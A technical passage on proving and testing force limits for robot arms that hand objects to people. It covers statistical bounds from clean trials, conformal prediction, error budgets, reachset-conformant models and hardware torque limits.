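This is good evidence that the policy uses the force limit but does not guarantee compliance with it. At a limit of 5.5 N, below the training range, compliance fell to zero, although the policy still slowed down and most insertions succeeded.

He and Deng trained the policy five times from different random starting points and used those five results as their sample, rather than the 5,760 episodes. The spread between the results gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 95% for average compliance. Treating every episode as independent would have given 85.8% plus or minus 0.9 points. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about the training method, while a claim about one finished policy should be based on trials of that policy.

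### What a clean record shows

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of exceeding the limit and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Setting it equal to a small number δ and solving for p gives the largest failure probability that is still compatible with the clean record:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With δ = 0.05, the bound has 95% confidence. Whatever the true probability is, at most 5% of such experiments would produce a bound below it. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

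| Trials, none above the limit | Bound with 95% confidence | Bound with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 360 | 0.83% | 1.27% |
| 4,603 | 0.065% | 0.10% |
| 300 million | 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilistic claim for the handover, at most 0.1% of runs with 99% confidence, therefore needs 4,603 clean trials. Testing alone cannot support the 10⁻⁸ in the argument that Liu cites, because that would need about 300 million clean trials, or 340 years of handovers at 100 an hour, day and night.

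If some trials fail, the bound is the p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures equals δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. This is the Clopper–Pearson method, which *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to policies whose inner workings are unknown. One failure in 360 trials raises the 95% bound from 0.83% to 1.31%. Reports should say whether a bound is one-sided. *Physical AI* gives 83.2% as the lower bound on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, because it uses a two-sided interval that reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. The one-sided bound is 86.1%, and only one side matters for a force limit.

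Pooling trials from different conditions gives a confidence figure only for the average across those conditions. In the tests of SARA shield, Thumm and colleagues took five measurements for each of 20 combinations of tool and body part. If all five measurements for one combination stay within the force limit, the 95% upper bound on how often that combination exceeds it is still 45%. If all 100 measurements stay within their limits, the upper bound on the average rate is 3.0%. One combination could still exceed its limit in 45% of contacts if the others never did, because the average would be 2.3%, below the 3.0% bound.

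The formula also assumes that the engineer fixes the policy and the number of trials in advance. If she tests ten versions and keeps one that passes, there are up to ten chances for a bad version to pass by luck. To keep 99% confidence overall, she has to use δ = 0.001 for each version, which raises the requirement from 4,603 clean trials to 6,905.

### Why twelve people are not 360 trials

The 360 handovers came from twelve people who each repeated the task 30 times. Mulkana and colleagues noticed that some people consistently allowed higher forces than others, so thirty gentle handovers with one relaxed person reveal little about someone who holds the hand stiffly. *CORE-RL* meets the independence condition by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every simulated episode. Repeated handovers with one person are not independent in this way, because the person stays the same.

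What counts as a trial depends on the claim. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects in the test, not on the number of attempts. The same reasoning applies to people:

| Claim | Unit that counts | Number | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further handovers with the same people and objects | Handover | 360 | 0.83% |
| Share of new people who would experience excess force at least once in 30 handovers | Person | 12 | 22% |
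| Share of new objects that would cause excess force at least once in 72 handovers | Object | 5 | 45% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the people and objects in the trials as random draws from everyone and everything the robot will meet. All the trials also used a single arm, so for a claim about other arms of the same model, the sample size is one and the bound is 95%, which provides almost no information.

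The effective number of independent trials lies between 12 and 360. Statisticians estimate it roughly by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between trials with the same person. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 360 handovers count as about 92 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3.2%. However, ρ for excess force cannot be estimated from a record with no cases of it. It is better to recruit more people and repeat less, since 360 randomly chosen people with one handover each would support the 0.83% bound for new people.

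### A force bound from ranks

Conformal prediction uses the measured forces, so it takes into account how far each one stayed below the limit, which a count of failures leaves out. The engineer records the peak force in n calibration runs and uses one of those values as an upper bound on the peak force in the next run. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the results is equally likely.

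If 99 calibration runs and one new run are exchangeable, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest peak force, so the new run has it with a probability of 1 in 100. The largest peak force in the 99 calibration runs is therefore a 99% upper bound for the new run. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that, in general, using the k-th smallest of n calibration values as the bound gives an error level of (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). This argument needs no contact model or assumption about the shape of the force distribution.

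The 99% is an average over calibration sets. If many laboratories each recorded 99 runs, took the maximum force as their bound and then made one more run, about 1% of them would see a higher force in that last run. But a laboratory whose 99 runs happened to be gentle has a bound that is too low, and it uses that bound for every later run.

For one particular calibration set of 99 runs, let u be the chance that a new run exceeds the largest observed force. Then u is greater than a given value x only if all 99 forces fell below the top fraction x of the distribution, which has probability (1 − x)⁹⁹. For x = 1% this is 37%, so more than a third of all calibration sets give a bound that new runs exceed more than 1% of the time. For 95% confidence that u is no greater than x, x has to be 3.0%. This is the zero-failure formula again, with the largest observed force in place of the limit. *Theoretical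 Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general version, in which the coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution centred on the nominal level.

An engineer who calibrates once and then runs the robot for months needs a guarantee that applies to the calibration set she has. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls this guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC) and places it among the classical tolerance regions. If she uses the largest force measured in calibration as her bound, she needs 299 runs for 99% coverage with 95% confidence. She would need only 99 runs if the 99% coverage had to hold only on average over calibration sets.

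Both guarantees average over people and hand positions. A bound that holds in 99% of all handovers could fail in 20% of handovers with one person, if that person appears rarely in the data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) extends the two-number guarantee to coverage at particular inputs. Alternatively, the engineer can calibrate separately for each group she cares about, but this multiplies the number of runs.

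The error level also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with counting failures in fresh test data. Choosing the conformal error level from the observed number of failures requires a correction for every number that could have occurred. In the paper's example with 1,500 simulated samples, this correction raised the average bound from 2.3% to 2.8%. If the force limit is given and the only question is how often the robot exceeds it, counting failures is better.

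### When the same data set the controller

Engineers often use trials to tune the robot, for example by raising its approach speed until some test contact reaches 50 N. The tuned robot then passes all those tests by design, so the zero-failure formula no longer applies in general. The scenario approach corrects for this. It treats each sampled situation as a constraint, finds the best settings that satisfy all of them, and bounds the probability that a new situation breaks the limit. With N independent scenarios and d tuned settings, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

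Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

For one tuned setting, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the result equals the zero-failure bound. Each further setting raises the bound as much as one more failure would. With 360 scenarios and 95% confidence, tuning only the approach speed gives an upper bound on ε of 0.83%, and tuning both speed and motor push gives 1.31%.

The theorem requires a convex problem, which means that if two choices of settings both satisfy a scenario, every mixture of them must satisfy it too. The formula for the peak force on a trapped hand, P + √(P² + mkv²), meets this condition when the settings are the push P and the speed v. Each scenario is a sampled combination of reflected mass m and hand stiffness k.

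The engineer may also discard scenarios that restrict the robot too much, but discarding one of the 360 when tuning two settings raises the bound to 2.0%. For a force limit, discarding a scenario means accepting a contact already known to exceed the limit.

A neural network fails both requirements. Its output is not convex in its weights, and ContactRL's policy has about 69,000 of them, far more than any feasible number of real trials. Variants exist for non-convex problems, but for a finished policy Dietrich and colleagues recommend the simpler method of testing it on samples that were not used in its design. This method requires little beyond independent samples.

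### Extrapolating beyond the largest force

All these methods stop at the data. If the largest of 360 forces is 10 N, they support no smaller failure probability for 50 N than for 10 N, although 50 N is surely rarer. Extreme-value methods try to estimate how much rarer. They fit a curve to the highest forces only and extend it. For forces above a high threshold u, the usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

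P(F > u + y) = p_u (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where p_u is the share of runs above u, σ sets the scale of the excess, and ξ sets how slowly the tail falls. For ξ = 0 the curve becomes the exponential p_u e^(−y/σ).

In the handover trials 95% of peaks were below 7 N, which leaves about 18 above. Suppose that those 18 exceeded 7 N by 1 N on average. (That average is an assumption for illustration.) Three curves with this same average give very different answers:

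| ξ | σ | Probability of more than 50 N in a handover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 N | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.2 | 0.8 N | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 N | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

With 18 values, the standard error of ξ is about 0.25, so one could hardly distinguish the first two rows from the data, even though they differ by a factor of more than 10¹³. A confidence interval that accounted for this error would cover most of that range.

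The method also assumes that runs are independent, that conditions do not change, and that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data. The last assumption is doubtful for contact forces, because the hardest contacts probably have different causes from the moderately hard ones. A peak of 9 N may come from a firm grip on a cylinder, while a peak of 200 N may occur only when a hand is trapped against a table. If no trial included a trapped hand, a curve fitted to the measured forces cannot predict one. Extrapolation is easier to defend when it goes only slightly beyond the data and a single mechanism produces the forces, such as one tool repeatedly striking one measuring device.

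### Per step, per run and per hour

A failure probability can look small just because it is stated per control step rather than per run. The 360 handovers, at an assumed 250 control steps each, contain 90,000 steps without excess force. If every step were an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the probability of excess force would be 0.0033% per step. Multiplying by 250 steps gives the same 0.83% per run as before, so counting steps instead of runs adds no evidence. Steps within a run are also far from independent.

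Adding up the probabilities of exceeding the force limit at each step gives a safe upper bound on the probability of exceeding it during the run, even if the steps are dependent. But it is usually better to record the peak force of each run and calibrate on that.

For λ, the rate of excessive contacts per hour, the zero-failure bound is

λ ≤ −ln δ / T

where T is the number of hours without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a million per hour with 95% confidence takes three million clean hours. Those hours have to contain the normal amount of contact, since an arm that stands idle at night gains hours but no evidence about force.

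### Combining a proof with a probability

A proof can reach small probabilities that testing cannot, provided that its assumptions hold. Let A be the event that every assumption holds throughout a run: the hand moves no faster than the claim allows, its stiffness is within the range, the arm tracks its commands closely enough, and so on. The proof shows that the force F cannot exceed the limit L when A holds. Therefore

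P(F > L) = P(F > L and A) + P(F > L and not A) ≤ 0 + P(not A)

The chance of excess force is at most the chance that at least one assumption fails. That chance is at most the sum of the assumptions' separate failure probabilities, even if the assumptions tend to fail together.

Each of those probabilities usually comes from data and has its own confidence level. Suppose an engineer checks three assumptions in separate sets of 3,000 independent runs and finds no violation. Each set gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the probability of a violation, with 99% confidence. Adding the bounds gives 0.46%, and adding the chances of error leaves 97% confidence. If she checks all three in the same 3,000 runs and counts any violation as a failure, the bound on the total is 0.15% with 99% confidence.

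This method gives the same 0.15% as 3,000 clean force measurements would, but assumptions are often easier to observe than forces. A camera can record hand speeds at a workbench for months without a robot, and nobody has to be struck. The bound is also cautious, since most violations of an assumption probably do no harm. But people may move differently once an arm is reaching for their hand, so some of the recordings have to include the robot.

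Simulated runs are even easier to collect. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how a large number of simulated runs can tighten a confidence interval based on a few real ones. This approach is promising for estimating average success rates. For rare excess forces, the real runs would also have to show how well the simulator predicts hard contacts, and a few gentle runs provide almost no information about that.

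Two other sources of doubt are harder to include in P(not A). Failures of sensors, brakes and other hardware need their own term, usually a rate per hour. An error in the proof or the verifier affects either every run or none. If an engineer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the proof contains a serious error, she should be less confident than a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁸ implies.

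### After a change of task, tool or policy

A figure from trials applies only to the system and distribution of situations tested. For He and Deng's policy, compliance fell from 85.8% to 32.5% when the contact was 25% stiffer, and to 14.9% when friction was slightly above the training range. It fell to zero when all the changes in the test, including sensor noise and a shifted fixture, were applied together.

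If only the mix of situations changes, the trial results can still give a bound on the failure probability, though a weaker one. Suppose 90% of handovers stay as they were in the trials and 10% involve a new, untested tool. In the worst case, every handover with the new tool fails, and the 0.83% becomes 0.9 × 0.83% + 10%, or 10.7%. If no new kinds of situation appear and none becomes more than three times as common, the failure probability can at most triple, to 2.5%. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* addresses this second case for prediction sets, assuming that the inputs change in frequency but each input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

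A policy update breaks that condition, because the same hand position can now lead to a different motion and force. However small the change to the network, the old trials no longer support the confidence figure, and the count restarts at zero. *Physical AI* notes that even changing the control rate or the length of the observation history alters the system under evaluation. At 100 handovers an hour, repeating the 4,603 trials takes 46 hours for every update, excluding the time to recruit enough people.

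A proof about a filter beneath the policy reduces the work of verifying the system again after a policy update, because the proof and the data on hand stiffness or braking performance remain valid. Hand speed needs a new check, since people may pull away if the updated policy makes the robot approach faster. A new gripper leaves the network unchanged but alters the reflected mass, the contact area and perhaps the braking distance, so both the proof and the data behind its assumptions need revision.

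## Making the model cover the real arm

An engineer who fits a new gripper will know to revise the proof. Other differences between the arm and its model exist from the start, and they can make the force limit wrong for the real arm even when the proof is correct. The verification model therefore needs a range for every quantity the engineer does not know exactly, and the real arm's values must stay within those ranges.

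### From the motor to the skin

The software controls the motor current and calculates torque by multiplying the current by a torque constant. If the true constant is 5% higher than the software's value, every torque is 5% too high. A joint that needs 15 N·m to hold the arm up then pushes upwards with an extra 0.75 N·m, or 1.5 N at half a metre, even when the policy requests no force. An error in the measured current adds or subtracts a fixed torque, which the gearbox multiplies. Four joints of the Schunk LWA-4P arm that Liu tested have a gear ratio of 160, so 0.01 N·m at the motor becomes 1.6 N·m at the joint. In the model, the error in the constant is a factor between, say, 0.95 and 1.05, and the error from the current is an interval added to the torque.

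Gearbox friction opposes motion, so it usually lowers the force of an arm that is moving into a hand. Once the arm has stopped, friction can act in either direction. Half a metre from the joint, 6 N·m of friction can let the arm keep pressing with 12 N more than its motor torque alone would produce. Liu identified constant friction of about 6 N·m in three joints of the Schunk arm and about 2 N·m in the two nearest the gripper. In the second joint, friction that depends on speed added about 5 N·m at half a radian per second. The friction model leaves out stiction, the extra resistance of a joint close to zero speed, although the joints of an arm pressing on a hand are in that state. A force proof can cover this by letting the friction torque take any value between its two extremes whenever the joint is at rest. Software that compensates for friction needs a further allowance, because overestimating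 the friction makes the arm push too hard.

Many light arms also have elastic joints. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, in *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), model each joint of a 14 kg arm as a spring between motor and link:

τ = K(θ − q)

Here θ is the motor's angle, measured after the gearbox, q is the link's angle, and K is the joint stiffness. Modelling the motor separately adds an angle and a speed for each joint, which doubles the state variables of a seven-joint arm from 14 to 28. With K = 10,000 N·m/rad and a load of 20 N·m, the two angles differ by 0.002 radian, or 1 mm at half a metre. If the software infers contact force from the motor's position, that millimetre causes an error of 75 N when the arm presses on a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. In an impact, the joints' elasticity delays the part of the force that comes from the rotors. A rigid model can still give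 a safe upper bound from F = √(2KT), where K is now the hand's stiffness, provided that T includes the rotors' kinetic energy and the energy already stored in the joints.

An unreported payload changes both weight and inertia. If the gripper carries 1 kg that the controller does not know about, the arm presses down with an extra 9.8 N. If the gripper drops a 1 kg part that the controller still compensates for, the arm pushes up with the same extra force. The extra kilogram also raises the reflected mass from, say, 4.26 to 5.26 kg, which increases the peak force of an impact on a trapped hand by 11%. The model should use one uncertain mass for both effects, because two separate ranges would allow impossible combinations, such as a tool that is heavy for gravity and light for inertia.

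A stiffer contact always raises the force, but the amount depends on what causes the force. Doubling the stiffness raises the peak force of an impact by 41%, but it doubles the force from a given distance of unwanted travel. The engineer therefore has to know which of these forces a bound depends on before deciding how carefully to measure stiffness.

Sensor errors matter if the controller uses the reading to decide when to stop. A force sensor that reads 2 N low lets the arm press 2 N too hard, and the model represents this as an interval added to the measurement. Limited bandwidth makes the reading late: a simple 100 Hz low-pass filter lags a steadily rising force by 1.6 milliseconds. Sensors can also saturate. In crash tests at 1 m/s, Haddadin and colleagues saw joint torques exceed the specified maximum for several milliseconds, while a mechanical stop limited how far the torque sensor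 could deflect. A proof may treat a saturated reading only as a minimum for the true torque. (Someone who tampers with a sensor can cause larger errors than any of these ranges allow.)

Wear and temperature change the other quantities. Warm grease reduces friction, so more of the motor's torque reaches the hand. Warm magnets weaken, which lowers the torque constant. Worn gears have more play, and worn brakes take longer to stop the arm. When Liu replayed identical motor torques on the Schunk arm, joint temperature was one of the main reasons the movements differed. The model can include temperature as an input, or its ranges can be wide enough to cover both a cold start and the end of a shift. Tests that begin only after the arm has warmed up miss part of that range.

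### How much force a delay adds

Suppose that the gripper meets a trapped hand at 0.25 m/s and that the software needs 10 milliseconds to react. If the arm does not slow down, the gripper travels another 2.5 mm, and against 75 N/mm this adds

75 × 2.5 ≈ 188 N

This figure is for an arm whose stiff position loop keeps its speed constant. If the motors stop pushing at first touch, an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kg slows down against the hand. The force then reaches 137 N in the same 10 milliseconds and peaks at 141 N after another 2 milliseconds. At constant speed, the force passes 50 N after 2.7 milliseconds.

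Detecting the contact takes up part of the delay. Haddadin and colleagues estimate the external torque by comparing the arm's momentum with the momentum that the known torques should have produced. Their estimate follows the true torque through a filter with a time constant T. If the external torque rises at a steady rate a, the estimate after time t is

r(t) = a[t − T(1 − e^(−t/T))]

In the example, the torque at half a metre rises by 9.4 N·m per millisecond. Suppose the detection threshold is 10 N·m, which corresponds to 20 N in a slow push. With T = 10 milliseconds, the estimate crosses the threshold after 5 milliseconds, when the true force is already 94 N. With T = 2 milliseconds, the true force at detection is 47 N, but the faster filter lets through more sensor noise, so the engineer may have to raise the threshold. In a real collision with a person's chest at 0.7 m/s, detection took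 about 14 milliseconds.

A model can include a delay by storing the last command and the last measurement as extra state variables. Liu used the same recordings from a six-joint arm to compare a model without delays to one with a delay of one sampling step for the command and one for the measurement. The model without delays needed so much added uncertainty that its reachable sets were 8 to 15 times as large, depending on the joint. An unmodeled delay looks like a random disturbance, and the model has to allow for that disturbance at every moment and in either direction. Modeling the delay makes the bound more accurate and easier to satisfy.

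### A lower limit for the controller

An error budget adds up these effects and subtracts the total from the limit on true force. For example, a stiff arm presses slowly on a trapped hand and begins to brake when its wrist sensor reads F_c. The true force must stay within 50 N. The numbers below assume a hand stiffness of 75 N/mm, a total lag of 11.6 milliseconds from the filter and the software, a braking deceleration of 1 m/s², and a sensor that may read 2% low.

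| Source of extra force | 5 mm/s | 10 mm/s | 20 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor bias and drift, up to 1.5 N | 1.5 N | 1.5 N | 1.5 N |
| Tool up to 0.1 kg heavier than stated | 1.0 N | 1.0 N | 1.0 N |
| Travel during the lag | 4.4 N | 8.7 N | 17.4 N |
| Travel while braking | 0.9 N | 3.8 N | 15.0 N |
| Sum | 7.8 N | 15.0 N | 34.9 N |
| Highest permitted reading F_c | 41 N | 34 N | 15 N |

The last row gives the threshold, 0.98 × (50 − sum). Above about 26 mm/s, the sum exceeds 50 N, so no threshold is low enough. The table leaves out rounding in the network because it is too small to matter.

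A worst-case claim requires a plain sum of the error terms. Engineers often take the square root of the sum of squares instead, which at 10 mm/s would give 9.6 N rather than 15.0 N. That method estimates the typical size of independent random errors, but the lag and the braking distance add force in every contact.

The arm cannot react in time to lower the peak of an impact, so there the budget has to produce a speed limit. Rearranging the earlier formula for a trapped hand, with a force limit L and a motor push P, gives

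v ≤ √(L(L − 2P) / (mk))

The handover claim had P = 10 N, m = 4.3 kg and k = 75 N/mm, which permits a closing speed of 68 mm/s. Suppose that torque errors and friction can raise P to 14 N, that the tool may add 0.4 kg to m, and that the arm may move 5 mm/s faster than planned. The permitted closing speed then falls to 51 mm/s. After subtracting 20 mm/s for the hand's own motion, the gripper may move at 31 mm/s instead of 48 mm/s. The force limit is the same, but the approach takes about 50% longer.

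### Fitting the model to the measurements

The weakness of such a budget is that someone has to think of every row and supply every number. Reachset conformance replaces most of that guesswork with measurements of the whole system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) defines it as the requirement that, at each time step, the model's reachable set contains all outputs of the real system. If the model meets this requirement and its reachable set contains no force above the limit, the real force never exceeds the limit.

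Reachset conformance is the weakest of three relations that researchers use. A simulation relation requires the model to match the robot's internal states as well as its outputs. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each complete output trajectory of the robot in a single run. Under reachset conformance, the force measured at 5 milliseconds can match one run of the model and the force at 10 milliseconds can match another. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this permits simpler models with smaller uncertainties and is enough for safety properties. If the force limit drops 0.5 seconds after first touch, the engineer should include the time since touch among the outputs, because a reachable set that mixes early and late contacts cannot show which limit applies.

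In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) turn the definition into an optimisation problem. They look for the model parameters and uncertainties that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. An ordinary fit, by contrast, minimises the average error and leaves many measurements outside the prediction.

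Suppose that three tests compress a pad by 1, 2 and 3 mm and measure 34, 61 and 102 N. The model is F = kx + e, where e is an unknown error in some interval. With k = 30 N/mm, the errors are 4, 1 and 12 N, so the interval is 11 N wide. With k = 34 N/mm, they are 0, −7 and 0 N, and the interval is 7 N wide, which is the smallest possible. The conformant model therefore uses k = 34 N/mm and an error between −7 and 0 N. It predicts 129 to 136 N for a compression of 4 mm. If a fourth test at 4 mm measures 150 N, perhaps because the pad stiffens as it compresses, that result refutes the model and the program has to fit it again.

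For linear models, an inner loop finds the smallest error sets by linear programming, and an outer loop varies parameters such as k. The inner loop checks whether each measurement lies in the reachable set, so the computed set must be exact or too small, because one that is too large could hide a mismatch. When the verifier later compares the reachable set with the force limit, the computed set must instead be exact or too large.

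Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on robot manipulators in which the researchers excluded outliers from their measurements. For a force limit, outliers may be the hard contacts that the proof is supposed to cover, so an engineer should remove one only after finding a fault in the measurement.

### Liu's experiments with an arm and a hand

To identify the Schunk arm, Liu recorded the motor torques of 38 random movements and chose four starting points in each. From each of these 152 points, the arm replayed the same torques 15 times, for up to 5 seconds. With no feedback to correct them, the 15 runs drifted apart, revealing the uncertainty. The program then found the smallest uncertainties with which the model enclosed all 2,280 runs. The table gives the uncertain torque at each joint, in newton-metres, for a model that must contain only the measured positions and for one that must also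 contain the velocities.

| Joint | Positions only | Positions and velocities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 to 1.9 | −2.7 to 3.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 to 1.0 | −2.3 to 7.2 |
| 3 | −1.8 to 1.6 | −6.9 to 2.6 |
| 4 | −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| 5 | −0.7 to 0.2 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.0 to 1.0 |

A proof about impact force depends on speed, so it needs the wider ranges. The 7.2 N·m uncertainty in joint 2 corresponds to a force of 14 N half a metre from the joint. If the arm in the handover had this uncertainty, the motor push in the formula above would rise from 10 to 24 N, and the permitted closing speed would fall from 68 to 15 mm/s. The claim allows 20 mm/s for the hand alone, so the gripper could not approach.

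The program minimises the total size of the reachable sets, which may put uncertainty where it most weakens a force proof. In the wider model, the starting speed of joint 1 is uncertain by up to 1.2 radians per second, or 0.6 m/s at half a metre from the joint. Friction soon damps out this uncertainty in the model, but a proof of a speed limit could not use the first moments of the prediction. A different objective, such as the size of the force prediction alone, would probably have distributed the uncertainty differently.

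Liu and Althoff's online filter uses two collision models, one for a free hand and one for a hand resting on a table. They chose force as the only output of both models.

| | Free hand | Trapped hand |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 43 | 41 |
| Time covered after first touch | 0.06 s | 0.5 s |
| Identified stiffness | 5.4 N/mm | 29.9 N/mm |
| Identified damping | 55 N·s/m | 719 N·s/m |
| Uncertainty added to the force | −79 to 85 N | −70 to 38 N |

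Both stiffnesses are well below the 75 N/mm in the handover claim. Liu and Althoff explain that the program used the spring for the slow part of the collision and the added uncertainty for the fast, stiff part. The 29.9 N/mm is therefore not a measurement of a hand. Using it in the peak force formula without the added uncertainty would wrongly lower the calculated impact force by 37% compared with 75 N/mm.

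A conformant model is safe to use but may be too imprecise for a given force limit. Under the transient limit of 220 N, the uncertainty leaves 135 N for the rest of the predicted force when the hand is free and 182 N when it is trapped. Under a 50 N limit, the free-hand model would rule out all contact, because its upper bound is 85 N even for a collision at zero speed.

### Contact with a stiff surface

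*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extended the method to models that switch between free motion and contact. Two small three-joint arms struck a wooden board at seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s, five times per speed, while a sensor recorded the force 1,000 times per second. The paper's program fits the two modes separately and adds uncertainty to both the motion and the moment of contact.

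A model fitted to ten contacts of the first arm, at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, also covered all 15 contacts at three speeds in between. It failed at 0.25 m/s because the larger force tilted the arm's mounting. Few engineers would have included this tilt in an error budget, and the ten slower contacts showed no sign of it. The result supports interpolating between tested speeds but is evidence against extrapolating beyond them.

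Adding one contact at 0.25 m/s to the data fixed the model but raised the upper end of the uncertainty added to the contact force from 186 to 293 N. With an example safety threshold of 300 N, that leaves only 7 N for the contact itself, even at low speeds, where the mount hardly tilts. A separate model for each speed range, or one that includes the tilt, would avoid adding this much uncertainty to slow contacts because of a problem that occurs only in fast ones.

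Tang and Althoff also added a single contact from the second arm to the original ten. The new model covered most measurements of both arms, but some positions of the second arm lay outside it by less than 0.2 mm for 0.05 seconds. They suggest running more tests or slightly enlarging the set. This miss still matters for a hard limit, because 0.2 mm at a stiffness of 75 N/mm is 15 N.

### What finite tests leave open

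*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines conformance over all admissible starting states and input sequences, which are too many for any laboratory to test. A single measurement outside the reachable set refutes conformance, but no number of measurements inside it guarantees that the next will also fall inside. Liu therefore distinguishes between checking conformance with tests and proving it, which tests cannot do.

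The 2,280 runs of the Schunk arm are weaker evidence than 2,280 independent tests would be, because the program chose the uncertainties to enclose those runs. Fresh tests, which played no part in that choice, are more informative. If the 15 contacts at intermediate speeds had been independent random draws from the arm's future work, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 18%, with 95% confidence, on the chance that a new contact leaves the model's sets. That is the figure to use for this assumption when combining a proof with a probability, and only more fresh tests can lower it.

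The choice of tests also matters. Liu used mostly random tests and suggests searching for boundary cases instead. For a force limit, these would include a cold arm, the heaviest permitted tool, a nearly straight elbow and the stiffest surface the claim covers. Such tests are difficult to run on a human hand for ethical reasons. Liu and Althoff limited the number of tests for safety and call for tests on more varied tissue. A measuring device can replace the hand in hard impacts, but someone must show that the device is at least as stiff as the hands it represents.

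Liu also proposes checking conformance while the robot works and switching to a fail-safe action if a measurement leaves the reachable set. This suits slow changes, because an arm with a worn gearbox or an unreported payload will probably deviate from the model while it is still moving through the air, and can stop before it touches anyone. The check is much less useful when a person's hand is stiffer than the model assumes, because the first sign of that error is the excess force.

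### Margins, estimates and conformance compared

A fixed margin is the easiest option to set up, but it restricts the robot in every contact. In the pressing example, it reduced the usable reading from 50 to 34 N at 10 mm/s. That reduction applies even when the sensor has no bias and the tool has exactly the stated weight. The margin also covers only the causes of error that were listed when it was set, and for the wooden board that list would have omitted the mount.

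Estimating the disturbance online lets the robot adapt to the errors actually present. For example, it can learn the weight of a part after picking it up, so the model no longer has to allow for every possible payload. But a momentum observer cannot distinguish an error in its own model from a person's push. Haddadin and colleagues therefore set the detection threshold at 10% of each joint's maximum torque, and report later versions with 3–5%. For a joint with an assumed maximum of 100 N·m, these thresholds correspond to 20 N and 6–10 N at half a metre. A push below the threshold goes undetected, so a guarantee has to subtract the threshold force from the usable force. Filtering out slow changes halved the original threshold, but a gradually clamped hand also produces a slow change in torque, so a second, less sensitive estimate has to run alongside.

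The estimate does not justify a faster approach either. When the arm struck a spring-mounted test device at 0.4 m/s, none of the reactions that Haddadin and colleagues tried lowered the first force peak, which was over in less than 25 milliseconds. The reactions helped after that peak and in collisions with softer parts of the body. In chest collisions at 0.7 m/s, stopping or yielding kept the force below about 75 N and brought it to zero within 100 milliseconds.

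Conformance requires test time and reduces the usable force by an amount that depends on how well the model's structure fits the robot. For the free hand, the loss was 85 of 220 N. Adding the missing delay to the arm's model shrank the reachable sets by a factor of at least eight without new tests. The computation is modest. With the other parameters fixed, Tang and Althoff needed 4 to 14 minutes to fit the uncertainties to ten contacts. Repeating the experiments after a change of gripper or controller is the larger burden. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, recent results show that conformant models of subsystems combine into a conformant model of the whole. With separate models for arm, gripper and hand, a new gripper would require new tests of the gripper alone.

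For the handover, it is reasonable to identify the arm and its low-level controller by conformance, because they can run thousands of tests without anyone present. An online estimate can then track payload and friction between contacts. The fixed margin covers what neither method can measure beforehand, mainly the stiffness of the next person's hand and the wear that builds up before the next inspection.

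## Hardware limits, attacks and acceptance tests

A conformant model describes an arm whose sensors, software and motor drives work as they did in the tests. If one of them breaks, or someone tampers with it, the force on a person's hand depends on limits that apply regardless of what the policy commands.

### Limits that do not depend on the policy

The simplest hardware limit is a small motor, which caps the joint's torque as the software clamp does but has no code that could fail. A current limit in the motor drive caps the torque of a larger motor. Drives usually correct the current thousands of times per second, so this limit acts within about a millisecond. Neither method limits the arm's momentum.

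In a slip clutch, a spring presses discs together, and they slide if the torque exceeds what their friction can transmit. The clutch needs no sensor or computer, so it acts at once. It also disconnects the motor's rotor, whose inertia the gearbox multiplies, but the links beyond the clutch keep their momentum. The UR10, a larger relative of the UR3e, has friction clutches in its joint brakes. According to a manual from its manufacturer, Universal Robots (2015), a person can move the unpowered arm in an emergency by pushing it with about 500 N. Moving the arm this way may help to free someone, but the force required is ten times the handover limit.

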